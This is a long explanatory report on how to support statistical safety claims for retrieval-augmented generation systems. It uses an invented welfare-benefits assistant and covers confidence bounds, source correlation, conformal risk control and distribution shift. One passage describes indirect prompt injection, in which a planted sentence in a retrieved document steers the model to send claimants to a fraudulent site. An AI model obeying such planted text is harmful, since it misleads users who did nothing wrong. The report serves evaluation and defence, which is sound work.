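# What evidence supports a claim that a retrieval-augmented generation system is safe across sources and configurations

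## What a retrieval-augmented system is and what a safety claim about it says

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question from documents that a search component looks up when the question is asked. Lewis, Perez, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, presented it as a remedy for known weaknesses of language models, which use the facts stored in their parameters imprecisely, cannot easily take in new ones and give no source for their answers. Organisations now use RAG to let staff and customers ask questions about policy manuals, ticket archives or the open web.

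The evidence that a retrieval-augmented system is safe comes from tests, and each test uses particular documents and questions, a particular prompt, and a model running on particular servers. How far a result applies to other documents and settings depends on how the system works and on exactly what the safety claim covers.

This report uses an invented example throughout. A developer builds an assistant that answers the public's questions about welfare benefits. It draws on ten sources, including a housing benefit manual, guidance notes on disability payments and an archive of answered letters. The developer writes one prompt, rents the model from one provider (the company whose servers run it) and tests the assistant on 300 questions, 30 for each source, collecting one answer per question. An answer counts as unsafe if it contains a false or unsupported statement that could cause a claimant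 to lose money or a right. None of the 300 answers is unsafe.

### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the developer splits the documents into chunks, converts each chunk into a vector and stores the vectors in a database, according to the survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025). A vector is a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. When a question arrives, the retriever converts it into a vector too and fetches the chunks that match best. The software then adds those chunks to the prompt, and the model uses the full prompt to write an answer.

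Systems differ in how they retrieve passages and in what other stages they include. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, used BM25, a long-established formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, instead of vectors of this kind. They cut English Wikipedia into 20,464,398 paragraphs and gave the model the top five. Sharma (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describes stages that many systems add, such as rewriting the query before the search, re-ranking the results, and checking or rewriting the answer before the user sees it.

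An and colleagues write the last step as an equation. Slightly simplified, it reads:

r = G(i, D_k, q)

Here q is the user's query, D_k is the set of k documents the retriever picks, i is the developer's instruction (for instance, to answer only from the documents), G is the language model and r is the response. A fixed template joins the instruction, documents and query into the single text that the model reads. If C is the whole document collection and R is the retriever, then D_k = R(q, C). The notation makes it easy to see what else changes when a developer changes one part of the system.

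| What changes | Benefits assistant | Term affected |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An eleventh manual joins the collection | C, and through it D_k |
| Retriever, chunk size or number of documents | Ten short chunks per question instead of five long ones | D_k, though C holds the same text |
| Prompt | A new line tells the model to be brief | i |
| Provider or model version | Another company hosts the same model | G |
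| Users | Advisers start to use it as well as claimants | q, and through it D_k |

The provider has its own row because G stands for everything between the assembled prompt and the response, which can differ between two companies' servers even when the model has the same name on both. A second provider may run the model at lower numerical precision, lay out the prompt differently or add its own filter, and the developer may not know.

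The query is used twice, once in the search and once in the prompt. A claimant who rewords a question can therefore get a different answer because the model responds differently to the new wording or because the retriever finds different pages. A developer cannot test the model G and the retrieved documents D_k separately and add up the results, because the answer r depends on the two together. An and colleagues obtained unsafe answers from safe models given safe documents. Comparing a model with and without retrieval also changes both the documents and the instruction. Without retrieval the equation becomes r = G(i′, q), where i′ is a different instruction, because the model can't be asked to answer from documents it hasn't been given.

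Sharma gives a probabilistic version of the same process:

P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(y | x, dᵢ) · P(dᵢ | x), summed over the top k documents

The probability of answer y to input x is the sum, over the retrieved documents, of the probability of y given each document, weighted by that document's relevance. This formula treats the documents separately. An and colleagues put them all in one prompt, where a single document can change what the model does with the rest. Their set-up is the more useful model for questions of safety.

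### Four things "unsafe" can mean

Researchers use the word "safety" for different things. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* mostly uses it for defence against attackers and harmful content, and covers wrong answers under reliability and leaks under privacy. An and colleagues call a response unsafe if it answers a question the model should have refused. At least four kinds of failure need separate names, and each starts in a different part of the equation.

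A system can help with a harmful request, for example by explaining how to forge a medical certificate when a user asks. The warning sign is in the query q, and safety training mostly teaches models to recognise and refuse such queries.

The system can also cause harm by making a false or unsupported statement in answer to an innocent query. For example, a widow asks how long she has to appeal, and the assistant says two months when she has one. The model may have departed from the documents, which is a lack of faithfulness, or it may have faithfully repeated an outdated page. The harm to the widow is the same either way, but the developer would fix the first fault in i or G and the second in C.

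A system can also fail by disclosing private documents, even when its answer is true. If a letter retrieved from the archive contains another claimant's name and illness, a correct and faithful summary does harm by revealing them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy risks in RAG, found that leaks take many forms along the pipeline. Private details can also leak from the model's training data.

Finally, the model can follow instructions hidden in a document, an attack called indirect prompt injection. For example, an attacker could put a sentence in a web page, or in a letter that ends up in the archive, telling the model to send claimants to a fraudulent site. This can work even when the user has done nothing wrong and the developer's instruction is sensible, because the template puts the attacker's sentence in the same text as the user's question and the developer's instruction.

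One answer can belong to two of these groups, as when a hidden instruction makes the model disclose a letter. But a good result on one group is weak evidence about another. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) tested 24 language models on newly generated prompts, with separate tests for refusing harmful requests, avoiding false answers and withholding personal details. Among the fourteen models in their main tables, the small Gemma-3-1B ranked fifth on harmful requests, handling 93.8% of them safely, but last on false answers, avoiding them only 46.4% of the time. Gemini 3 scored 55.5% on harmful requests, next to last, and 92.7% on false answers, second best. GPT-120B ranked first on harmful requests at 99.4% but withheld personal details in only 33.1% of attempts to extract them.

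The privacy results also suggest why. The models leaked personal details in 93.9% of cases on average when asked to rewrite a confidential record in other words, but in 14.9% when asked for similar information in a structured database query. Paraphrasing looks harmless, so nothing in the request triggers a refusal. The disagreement between the rankings matters here, but the percentages are not failure rates to expect in service, because Deniz and colleagues tested the models without a retriever and selected items partly for being hard and for distinguishing between models.

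Averaging different kinds of tests into one safety score can make the score less informative. Deniz and colleagues examined an existing leaderboard whose safety score combined seven tests of refusal with two tests for harmful language in the output. They compared its ranking with the ranking on their new prompts using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. The value was −0.016 for the combined score and 0.670 for the seven refusal tests alone. The two kinds of tests had cancelled each other out, partly because a model that frequently refuses writes little text for a language filter to examine.

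*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), reports that an automated judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, averaged across models, while no model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of runs. A developer who tested only how readily these models refuse would therefore have measured a behaviour that rarely occurred under attack. A measure of general capability can't replace a test of resistance either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), written by the organisers of a public attack contest, concluded that a model's family and training mattered more to its resistance than its capability did.

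Benchmark designers often say what they leave out. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) put harmful questions to models that had Wikipedia articles in the prompt. They excluded privacy because they took Wikipedia to hold no private information, and specialised advice, such as legal or medical advice, because the category is poorly defined and depends on context. Both choices are reasonable for their purpose, but a benefits assistant's whole job is to give specialised advice. Even a perfect score on this benchmark would not show that the assistant can safely answer a question like the widow's.

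They also found that refusals can be misleading. They asked the model Phi-4 what method a named text describes for causing fatal car accidents. With no documents, it declined because the subject was dangerous. With unrelated gardening articles in the prompt, it replied that the documents contained nothing on the matter. Both replies are safe, and a simple count of refusals would not distinguish them. But the safety of the second depends on D_k lacking the answer, so a developer who adds a source that contains it has no reason to expect the model to keep refusing.

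### The parts of a claim

"The assistant is safe" leaves nearly everything open. A claim that a test could support or refute names the system, the use, the harm, the highest failure rate it allows, the confidence behind that figure, and the target population, meaning the queries, sources and configurations it covers. (A configuration is everything that stays fixed while the system runs: model version, provider, prompts, retriever settings, filters.)

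In symbols, let h(r) be 1 if a response commits the named harm and 0 if not, and let T be the target population. The failure rate is then

p_T = Pr[h(r) = 1], for a query, a source and a configuration drawn from T

and the claim is that p_T lies below some stated limit, with, say, 95% confidence. For most purposes the evidence for it takes the form of an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test result. How high that bound is after 300 clean answers is a matter of calculation.

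Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an observed failure rate depends jointly on the model, the procedure for provoking failures, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method. People tend to speak of "the model's failure rate" as if it were a property of the model alone, but changing any of the other four factors changes the rate even when the model stays the same. For example, a stricter judge changes the scoring rule, h, and therefore the observed failure rate, p_T.

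A safety claim also needs to state whether its failure rate counts prompts or responses. Kaur's example is the published report on Claude 2, a model from the company Anthropic, which gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 test prompts. The evaluators took five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that concerns users. The benefits developer took one answer per question, which avoids this ambiguity but does not show how a second answer to the same question would have turned out.

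Kaur also lists three conditions that an evaluation must meet before its result can be applied to deployment. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent actual use, and good performance must extend beyond the particular wordings in the test. A larger sample helps only with the first condition. Ten thousand more questions from the same ten manuals would tighten the bound for those manuals but not for any other manual.

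### Three targets, each wider than the last

The part that developers most often leave unsaid is T. For the benefits assistant it could be any of three populations.

The narrowest safety claim covers only the 300 test questions, with the same sources and settings. It does little more than report what happened in the test. It is still somewhat uncertain because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run could give different results.

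The second target is performance on new questions about the same ten sources, with nothing else changed. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes this target from the first. It calls performance on the fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and performance across the wider universe of similar questions generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test contains only some of the questions it could have included, and NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Which questions count as similar depends on how the test questions were chosen. If the developer drew the 300 questions at random from those that claimants had sent in, the wider universe is claimants' questions. If the developer's colleagues made them up, it is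 the kind of questions those colleagues think of, and people in distress may phrase theirs quite differently.

The broadest claim covers new sources or configurations, such as another manual, a revised prompt or a cheaper provider. Buyers usually want to know about this claim, but the 300 answers provide the least evidence for it. Kaur explains that a test with no failures limits the failure rate only under the conditions the evaluator sampled. It sets no limit on the failure rate in use without an assumption linking those conditions to the conditions of use. Suppose the ten tested sources are current and the eleventh is a folder of undated, superseded guidance. Every answer based on that folder could be wrong, and the test result would be the same.

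A linking assumption can be sound. If the eleventh manual comes from the same office as the other ten, in the same format and under the same editor, then ten clean sources are some reason for confidence in it. The assumption is about manuals, so evidence for it has to come from comparing manuals. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers running experiments on people who work with AI state the population, task and setting that a finding is meant to cover, and treat a single study as informative about one specific configuration.

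The developer has tried 300 questions, ten sources, one prompt and one provider, so 300 is the size of only one of the samples. With only one provider, the developer cannot estimate how much providers differ, however many questions they ask.

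## What a test sample can support, by calculation

If the benefits assistant gives 300 safe answers and no unsafe ones, that rules out only failure rates at which this result would have been very unlikely. The assistant may still fail at a lower rate. The highest rate still possible depends on how the developer picked the questions and on whether the claim covers only the ten tested sources or others like them.

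### The bound for a clean test

Suppose the developer drew the questions independently and at random from the target population, so that each has the same chance p of getting an unsafe answer. One answer is then safe with probability 1 − p, and all n answers are safe with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

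The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no unsafe answers in a sample of n = 300, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99% at 95% confidence, so the test supports a claim that the rate is at most 1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the bound rises to 1.5%. A single unsafe answer would have raised the 95% bound to about 1.6%.

Even a low failure rate can affect many people. If the assistant handles a million queries a year, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 unsafe answers and a 0.1% rate means 1,000. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the developer would need 2,995 clean answers, about ten times as many as they have.

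The calculation assumes that every label is correct, whether a person or an automated judge assigned it, and that the questions were drawn at random. The bound does not cover attacks, because an attacker chooses questions and documents deliberately. Certified defences against planted documents use a different kind of argument.

### Error bars when nothing fails

Researchers disagree about how to put error bars on small evaluations, and the disagreement matters most when a test has no failures. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. It recommends the textbook standard error, which for answers scored 0 or 1 is √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n), where s̄ is the average score and n is the number of questions. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. This interval relies on the central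 limit theorem, by which averages of many independent draws approximately follow a bell curve.

For the benefits assistant, s̄ is 0, so the standard error is 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give this zero-width interval as one reason to avoid the method on small tests. They also simulated 80,000 evaluations with known true accuracies and between 3 and 100 questions each. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

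They recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. For 300 clean answers, one-sided versions of these give upper limits of 0.89% and 0.99%. The formula above, which is the exact method, gives 0.99%. So among the sensible methods the choice hardly matters here. Bowyer and colleagues think the exact method too cautious in general, which is a fair complaint when the aim is to rank models by accuracy. For a safety bound, an interval that is slightly too wide is the better mistake. (Many software packages report a two-sided exact interval, whose upper end for this test is 1.2%, so a claim should say which kind it uses.)

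Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook method works well on benchmarks with thousands of questions, but they decline to say how many questions make it safe. The number of questions is a poor guide when failures are rare, because even ten thousand answers without a failure would produce an interval of zero width. They also address the concern that Bayesian results depend on the starting assumption. When they simulated models that mostly did well or mostly did badly, the Bayesian intervals generally contained the true value at least as often as the textbook ones.

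Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part due to which questions the test includes and a part due to the model's random choice of words. Asking each question several times shrinks only the second part. In his worked example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of repeats cuts it by more than two thirds. Ten answers to each of the 300 benefits questions would not be 3,000 independent trials, though they would reveal questions that the assistant gets wrong only occasionally.

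The balance between the two parts differs from task to task, and an average score doesn't show the difference. NIST compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on repeats of the same question but varied more from question to question. On judging whether logical arguments are valid, they varied more on repeats of the same question.

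### Questions that share a source

The 30 questions about the housing benefit manual depend on the same pages, written by the same office and cut into chunks by the same rule. If the manual is out of date, several answers will probably be wrong together. Statisticians measure this tendency with the within-source correlation ρ, which is 0 if two questions from one source are no more alike in outcome than any other two, and 1 if all questions from a source succeed or fail together. With m questions per source, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

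design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 30 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The 300 answers therefore carry about as much information as 300/6.8 ≈ 44 independent ones, and the bound is near 3/44, or 7%, instead of 1%. The table uses the exact formula in place of 3/n.

| Assumed correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
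| 0.05 | 2.45 | 122 | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 44 | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 26% |

These bounds are approximate, because the design effect describes a variance and a clean test is an extreme outcome. Two populations of sources with the same correlation of 0.2 can have different exact bounds. If about a quarter of sources each fail on a quarter of questions and the rest never fail, the bound on the average rate is about 6.5%. If the failure rates instead follow a smooth beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions, the bound is about 3.3%. The developer can't tell from a clean test which population the sources came from.

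A test with no failures also can't be used to estimate ρ. Miller's formula for the clustered standard error, which corrects for related questions, sums products of the answers' distances from the average score. When every answer has the same score, those distances are all zero, and so is the corrected standard error. Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction also produced intervals that were too narrow in small simulated tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters achieved the right coverage. That model requires a prior assumption about how much clusters differ, which largely determines the result when there are no failures.

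The developer therefore has to take a value of ρ from elsewhere and state it. Miller's results on real benchmarks offer a rough guide. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Squaring these ratios gives the design effects, which, together with the average cluster sizes, imply correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. All three tests measure right answers, not unsafe ones, and they group questions by passage or translation instead of by document collection. But the results suggest that 0.2 isn't a wildly pessimistic guess.

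When ρ is above zero, asking more questions about the same sources soon adds little to the effective sample. Asking 100 questions per source instead of 30 would raise the total from 300 to 1,000, but the effective sample only from 44 to 48. With ten sources and ρ = 0.2, the effective sample cannot exceed 50, however many questions the developer asks. Spreading the original 300 questions over 100 sources, three to each, would give an effective sample of 214 and a bound of 1.4%.

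### Treating sources as the sample

If the assistant will only ever use these ten sources, a claim about it does not need this correction, because the ten are the whole population of sources rather than a sample. The 1% bound then holds for their average failure rate, provided that the questions within each source are random and users consult the sources equally often. For any one manual, the evidence is only 30 clean answers, which gives a bound of 9.5%. If half of all real queries concern the housing benefit manual, its 9.5% bound gets half the weight, and the bound on the overall rate rises to nearly 5%.

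If the claim covers other sources of the same kind, the developer needs evidence about how sources differ, and the test contains only ten sources. A source counts as bad if it would produce at least one unsafe answer on a test like this one. The ten sources were drawn at random and none was bad. By the same formula, with n = 10, up to 26% of such sources could still be bad at 95% confidence. To get that figure below 5%, the developer would need 59 randomly drawn sources, none of them bad.

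A good source in this sense can still fail in use. A source with a true failure rate of 5% has about a 21% chance (0.95^30) of producing no failures in 30 questions. Allowing for these chance passes weakens the result further. After ten clean sources, as many as 33% of all such sources could have a failure rate of 5% or more, and the developer would need 75 clean sources, not 59, to show that fewer than one in twenty do.

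These calculations depend on random selection. Developers more often choose sources because they are available, already digitised or well maintained, and such sources are likely to be better than the ones left out. Ten manuals chosen for convenience therefore can't be used to calculate a bound for manuals in general. Similarly, testing the three hosting companies with which the office already has contracts provides evidence about only those three. Questions used to improve the assistant can't support a bound either. If a developer rewrote the prompt until all 300 answers were safe, they need fresh questions before they can calculate one.

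The office could arrange a random draw simply by listing every document collection it might connect over the next two years and picking some by lot. The resulting claim would cover only the collections on that list.

### Predicting the next source

Splitting sources into good and bad throws away information about how bad they are. A random-effects model gives each source its own failure rate p_s:

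logit(p_s) = μ + u_s

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, so any value of the right-hand side corresponds to a rate between 0 and 1. On this scale, μ is the value for a typical source, and u_s is how far source s is from that value. The model treats the u_s as random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind NIST's summary, proposes models of this family, called generalized linear mixed models, for AI evaluations in general. NIST fitted them to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, with questions instead of document sources as the units that vary. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, because they assume more about the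 data. NIST notes that evaluators can check only some of these assumptions.

The model separates two kinds of uncertainty that matter for a safety claim. The interval for the average failure rate over all sources narrows as the developer tests more sources. The interval for the next source's failure rate has to include the spread σ as well as the uncertainty about μ. Testing more sources improves the estimate of σ but doesn't make σ smaller, so the next manual's failure rate would still be uncertain even if the developer knew μ and σ exactly.

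If the median source has a failure rate of 1% and σ is 1, the average rate over all sources is about 1.6%. The average is higher than the median because a few sources are much worse than the rest. One source in twenty has a failure rate above about 5%. An office that adds 20 new collections should therefore expect one of them to fail at five times the median rate or worse, and it can't use the average to identify which one.

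The developer can also use the model to calculate which rates are consistent with a clean test. If the ten sources are a random sample and σ is 1, 30 clean answers from each source give a 95% upper bound of about 0.75% on the median source's rate. At that bound, the average rate would be about 1.2%, and one source in twenty would have a rate of 3.8% or more.

The clean test cannot reveal σ or ρ, but *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* gives some idea of σ's size. The 2026 paper tested language models on professional guidance in fields including teaching, diet and caregiving, and fitted a separate effect for each recommended practice. The standard deviations of these effects ranged from about 0.78 to 1.58. They describe variation in how often models answered correctly, so they are only a loose guide to unsafe answers. With a median rate of 1%,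 one source in twenty would have a rate above 3.5% at the low value of σ and above 12% at the high value.

A σ of 1 and a ρ of 0.2 describe different populations of sources. Around a median of 1%, a σ of 1 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.02. At such low rates, a correlation of 0.2 means that most sources are almost clean and a few are very bad. Ten well-edited manuals are probably closer to the population with a σ of 1. If some of the collections are folders of superseded guidance, the population with a ρ of 0.2 is the closer match, and the model's normal distribution understates how bad the worst source may be.

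With very few units, it can be better not to estimate how much they vary. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) analyses MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark whose questions are grouped into subjects, and the subjects into four domains. It models the variation between subjects but treats the domains as fixed, because four are too few to show how domains in general vary. A developer who has tested only two or three providers has the same problem and should report each provider's results separately.

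Configurations can take the place of sources in such a model. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) treats prompt templates as the sampled units and uses a small number of trials to estimate how much performance varies between them. Its method uses mixtures of beta distributions, and the paper reports more accurate estimates than competing methods on benchmark data. The method could help the benefits developer, who has tried one prompt, find out with few trials how much the wording matters. The estimate would still apply only to prompts like the ones the developer sampled.

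### When a test cannot tell systems apart

Small samples also make it easy to wrongly conclude that two systems are equally safe. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) wrote ten safety policies, on subjects such as privacy, self-harm and unqualified professional advice, and generated 25 adversarial prompts for each. After removing 24 prompts that an automated judge had scored inconsistently, he compared 20 commercial models by their average score over the ten policies. The best model averaged 86.2% safe responses and the worst 52.4%.

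An analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ by more than chance would explain, found some difference among the 20 models (p = 0.04). But a follow-up test that corrects for comparing all 190 pairs found no significant difference between any two models, even the best and worst, which were 34 points apart. Contreras attributes this to having only ten evaluations per model and expects that a larger set would confirm real differences. He is right not to conclude that the models are equal, because each model's ten scores varied widely, with standard deviations between about 19 and 34 points, and his summary figures imply that a gap had to be roughly 40 points to count as significant in the follow-up test.

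The one-way analysis also made differences between models harder to detect, because it counted differences between policies as noise. All 20 models were tested on the same ten policies, and some policies were far harder than others. The average score was 95.7% on misinformation but 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. A rough recalculation from the published summary figures, comparing models within each policy, reduces the noise from about 25 points to about 13. The gap needed for significance falls to about 21 points, and the difference between the best and worst models is well above that. Miller likewise recommends comparing two models question by question when both answered the same questions, so that the difficulty they share cancels out.

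Rare failures require much larger samples. If the benefits developer tests a second provider on another 300 questions, and the true failure rates are 1% at the first provider and 2% at the second, the test has less than one chance in five of finding a significant difference. A report that the two "did not differ significantly" on 300 questions each would therefore not rule out that the second provider harms twice as many claimants. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the developer would need about 2,300 questions at each provider.

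### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control adjusts a setting of the system until the expected harm falls below a chosen limit, whereas the bounds so far describe the system as it stands. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) sets out the general method. Suppose the benefits assistant scores how well the documents support each draft answer, and refers the claimant to a human adviser whenever the score is below a threshold λ. The loss is 1 if an unsafe answer reaches the claimant and 0 otherwise. Raising λ withholds more answers, so it never increases the loss on any question.

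The developer collects n labelled cases, known as calibration data, and works out the average loss R̂(λ) for each possible threshold. With B as the largest possible loss and α as the chosen limit, the rule is to take the smallest λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here B is 1, so if k unsafe answers pass the threshold, the condition becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With 300 cases and a limit of 1%, the developer may accept any threshold that lets through at most two unsafe answers, since 3/301 is just under 1%.

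The rule depends on exchangeability, which means that every possible order of the calibration cases and the next case is equally likely. The next query is then equally likely to be any one of the 301 cases, so its expected loss is the average over all of them. The developer has seen 300 of these losses, and the extra B/(n + 1) allows for the unseen one being as large as possible. The rule requires no assumption about the language model, which is much of its appeal for systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

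The conformal guarantee is an average over the calibration samples that the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can lead to a threshold that is too lax. With a fixed threshold and two unsafe answers in 300, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of unsafe answers is about 2.1%, roughly twice the 1% that the conformal rule guarantees on average. Some versions of the rule hold with high confidence for the particular calibration set in hand, but they require more data or a stricter threshold.

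The guarantee also averages over cases. An assistant that uses ten sources equally often could keep to a 1% failure rate overall while failing on 10% of the cases from one source and none from the others. Claimants who ask about that source's subject would get no protection from the guarantee. *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (2024) extends the method so that the guarantee holds within groups the developer names in advance, even if the groups overlap. Each group then needs its own calibration cases, so a source that nobody has sampled can't be one of the groups. If the developer calibrated each of the ten sources separately on 30 questions, the lowest limit they could certify for any source would be 1/31, or 3.2%, even with no failures.

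A retrieval system can easily violate the requirement that a stricter setting never increases the loss (monotonicity). For example, a filter that discards doubtful chunks might remove an outdated page, but it might also remove the only paragraph containing an exception to the rule. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this requirement the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the developer chose. One remedy is to replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any stricter one, but this is useful only when the original loss is nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof actually depends on stability, meaning that adding or removing one case barely changes the chosen setting, and that monotone losses are a special case in which this holds.

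### Conformal guarantees for retrieval systems

Two methods apply these ideas to the whole path from retrieval to answer. *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) produces a set of answers instead of one and guarantees that the set includes a correct answer with, say, 90% probability. It splits the permitted 10% error between the two stages. For example, the retriever returns enough passages to include the most relevant one with 95% probability, and the model, when given that passage, returns enough answers to include a correct one with 95% probability. The chance that either stage fails is then at most 10%.

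The guarantee holds only if the retriever can find the relevant passage within its top results and the model can produce a correct answer within its allotted attempts (30 per passage in the experiments). For each dataset, Li and colleagues selected 1,000 questions that met both conditions and used 300 for calibration, 300 for tuning and 400 for testing. Coverage met the guaranteed level. The experiments therefore confirm the mathematics on questions that the system could answer correctly. They leave out questions that the documents don't answer, which are an obvious danger for the benefits assistant. A set of answers is also awkward to give a claimant, because one that contains both "one month" and "two months" may satisfy the guarantee and still cause the widow to lose her chance to appeal.

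*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to supporting the kind of claim discussed here. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the average risk of one configuration, described by the number of retrieved examples, the number of answers generated and how different those answers must be. It can also certify a list of configurations together by dividing the permitted error among them. For the benefits assistant, suppose ten configurations each gave 300 clean answers. Joint 95% confidence across all ten requires testing each at 99.5%, which raises the bound for each modestly, from 1.0% to about 1.75%. However, the developer has to run all ten, and the certificate doesn't cover any other configuration.

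Kang and colleagues tested their bounds on Llama-2-7B, measuring risk as 1 minus ROUGE-L, a score for how closely the wording of an answer follows a reference text. The calculated bounds stayed above the observed risks by small margins. However, "appeal within one month of the decision" and "appeal within two months of the decision" share most of their words, so an answer can have a low risk on this scale and still cause someone to lose their right to appeal. The bounds hold for any loss between 0 and 1, so a developer could instead use h, the indicator of an unsafe response, once they have reliable labels for it. Kang and colleagues also prove that retrieval lowers their bound compared with the model alone, under conditions on the retriever and for a simplified one-layer model. Because this theorem concerns closeness to a reference answer, it doesn't contradict An and colleagues' finding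 that retrieval can make a safe model give unsafe answers.

### What a shift in conditions costs

Exchangeability fails when the queries or documents in use differ in kind from those in the calibration set. Researchers have restored the guarantee in several ways, but each requires information that a developer may not have.

Reweighting the calibration cases is the most direct correction. If letters from the archive made up 10% of the calibration cases but account for 50% of real queries, each archive case counts five times and each of the others counts less than once. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the developer knows these weights. If only the mix of queries has changed, and not the right outcome for each query, the developer can estimate the weights from unlabelled queries, though estimating them introduces errors. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone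 Losses* (2026) adds that large weights may require a larger calibration set for the bound to be useful, and that capping the weights generally biases the result. Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of document that is missing from the calibration set.

The other approach is to assume a limit on the size of the shift and calculate the worst case within it. Kang and colleagues measure the shift by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. In their experiments the bounds remained informative up to a distance of 0.2. That is a small shift, equivalent to an eleventh manual, unlike anything in the calibration set, attracting about 8% of the queries while nothing else changes. If every answer from that manual were unsafe, the overall failure rate would rise by 8 percentage points, and a worst-case bound has to allow for this.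 Their formula also adds terms for the limited sample, so 300 clean answers give a bound above 30% at 95% confidence. A claim about the new manual alone would involve a distance of 1, for which no such bound exists. The developer also has to supply the distance, which they could measure only by sampling the new conditions.

Experiments confirm that the loss of exchangeability matters in practice. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested filters that remove doubtful claims from an answer until the rest reaches a target level of factual accuracy. When the filters were calibrated on claims that GPT-4 had generated in earlier work, which had a different distribution from the test claims, accuracy could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. Some scoring methods that check whether a text logically supports a claim seemed to withstand the change, but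 filters using them kept far fewer correct claims.

The retriever can break the exchangeability assumption even when the users stay the same. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) used a conformal method to keep only chunks likely to come from the right source, which improved answers by up to 6% on some datasets. They warn that the statistical guarantee does not hold generally, because exchangeability depends on how the developer has set up the retriever. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls for recalibration after a distribution shift and adds that a stricter threshold cannot make up for an unreliable scorer. A benefits office that connects a new manual or changes its chunk size would therefore need newly labelled answers from the changed system before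 it could claim the old limit again.

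## Experiments that add retrieval to a model already tested for safety

Companies that train language models usually test their safety by sending harmful requests with no documents attached. A developer who builds a retrieval system on such a model can rely on the result only if the model refuses about as often when the prompt includes documents. Several research groups have checked this by asking models the same harmful questions with and without retrieval. They found that it does not hold for many models, but they disagree about how much harmless documents reduce safety.

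The experiments measure whether the system helps with harmful requests. They give little information about false statements to innocent users, the main danger with the benefits assistant. But they are the most direct evidence on whether a safety result for the model G still holds when the documents D_k are added.

### Wikipedia paragraphs in the prompt

An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions. The questions came from nine existing collections and covered 16 categories of harm, such as malware, fraud and physical violence. Each model answered in three settings: from its own knowledge, from five retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs only, and from both together. The instructions were otherwise worded nearly the same. An automated judge, Llama Guard 2, labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

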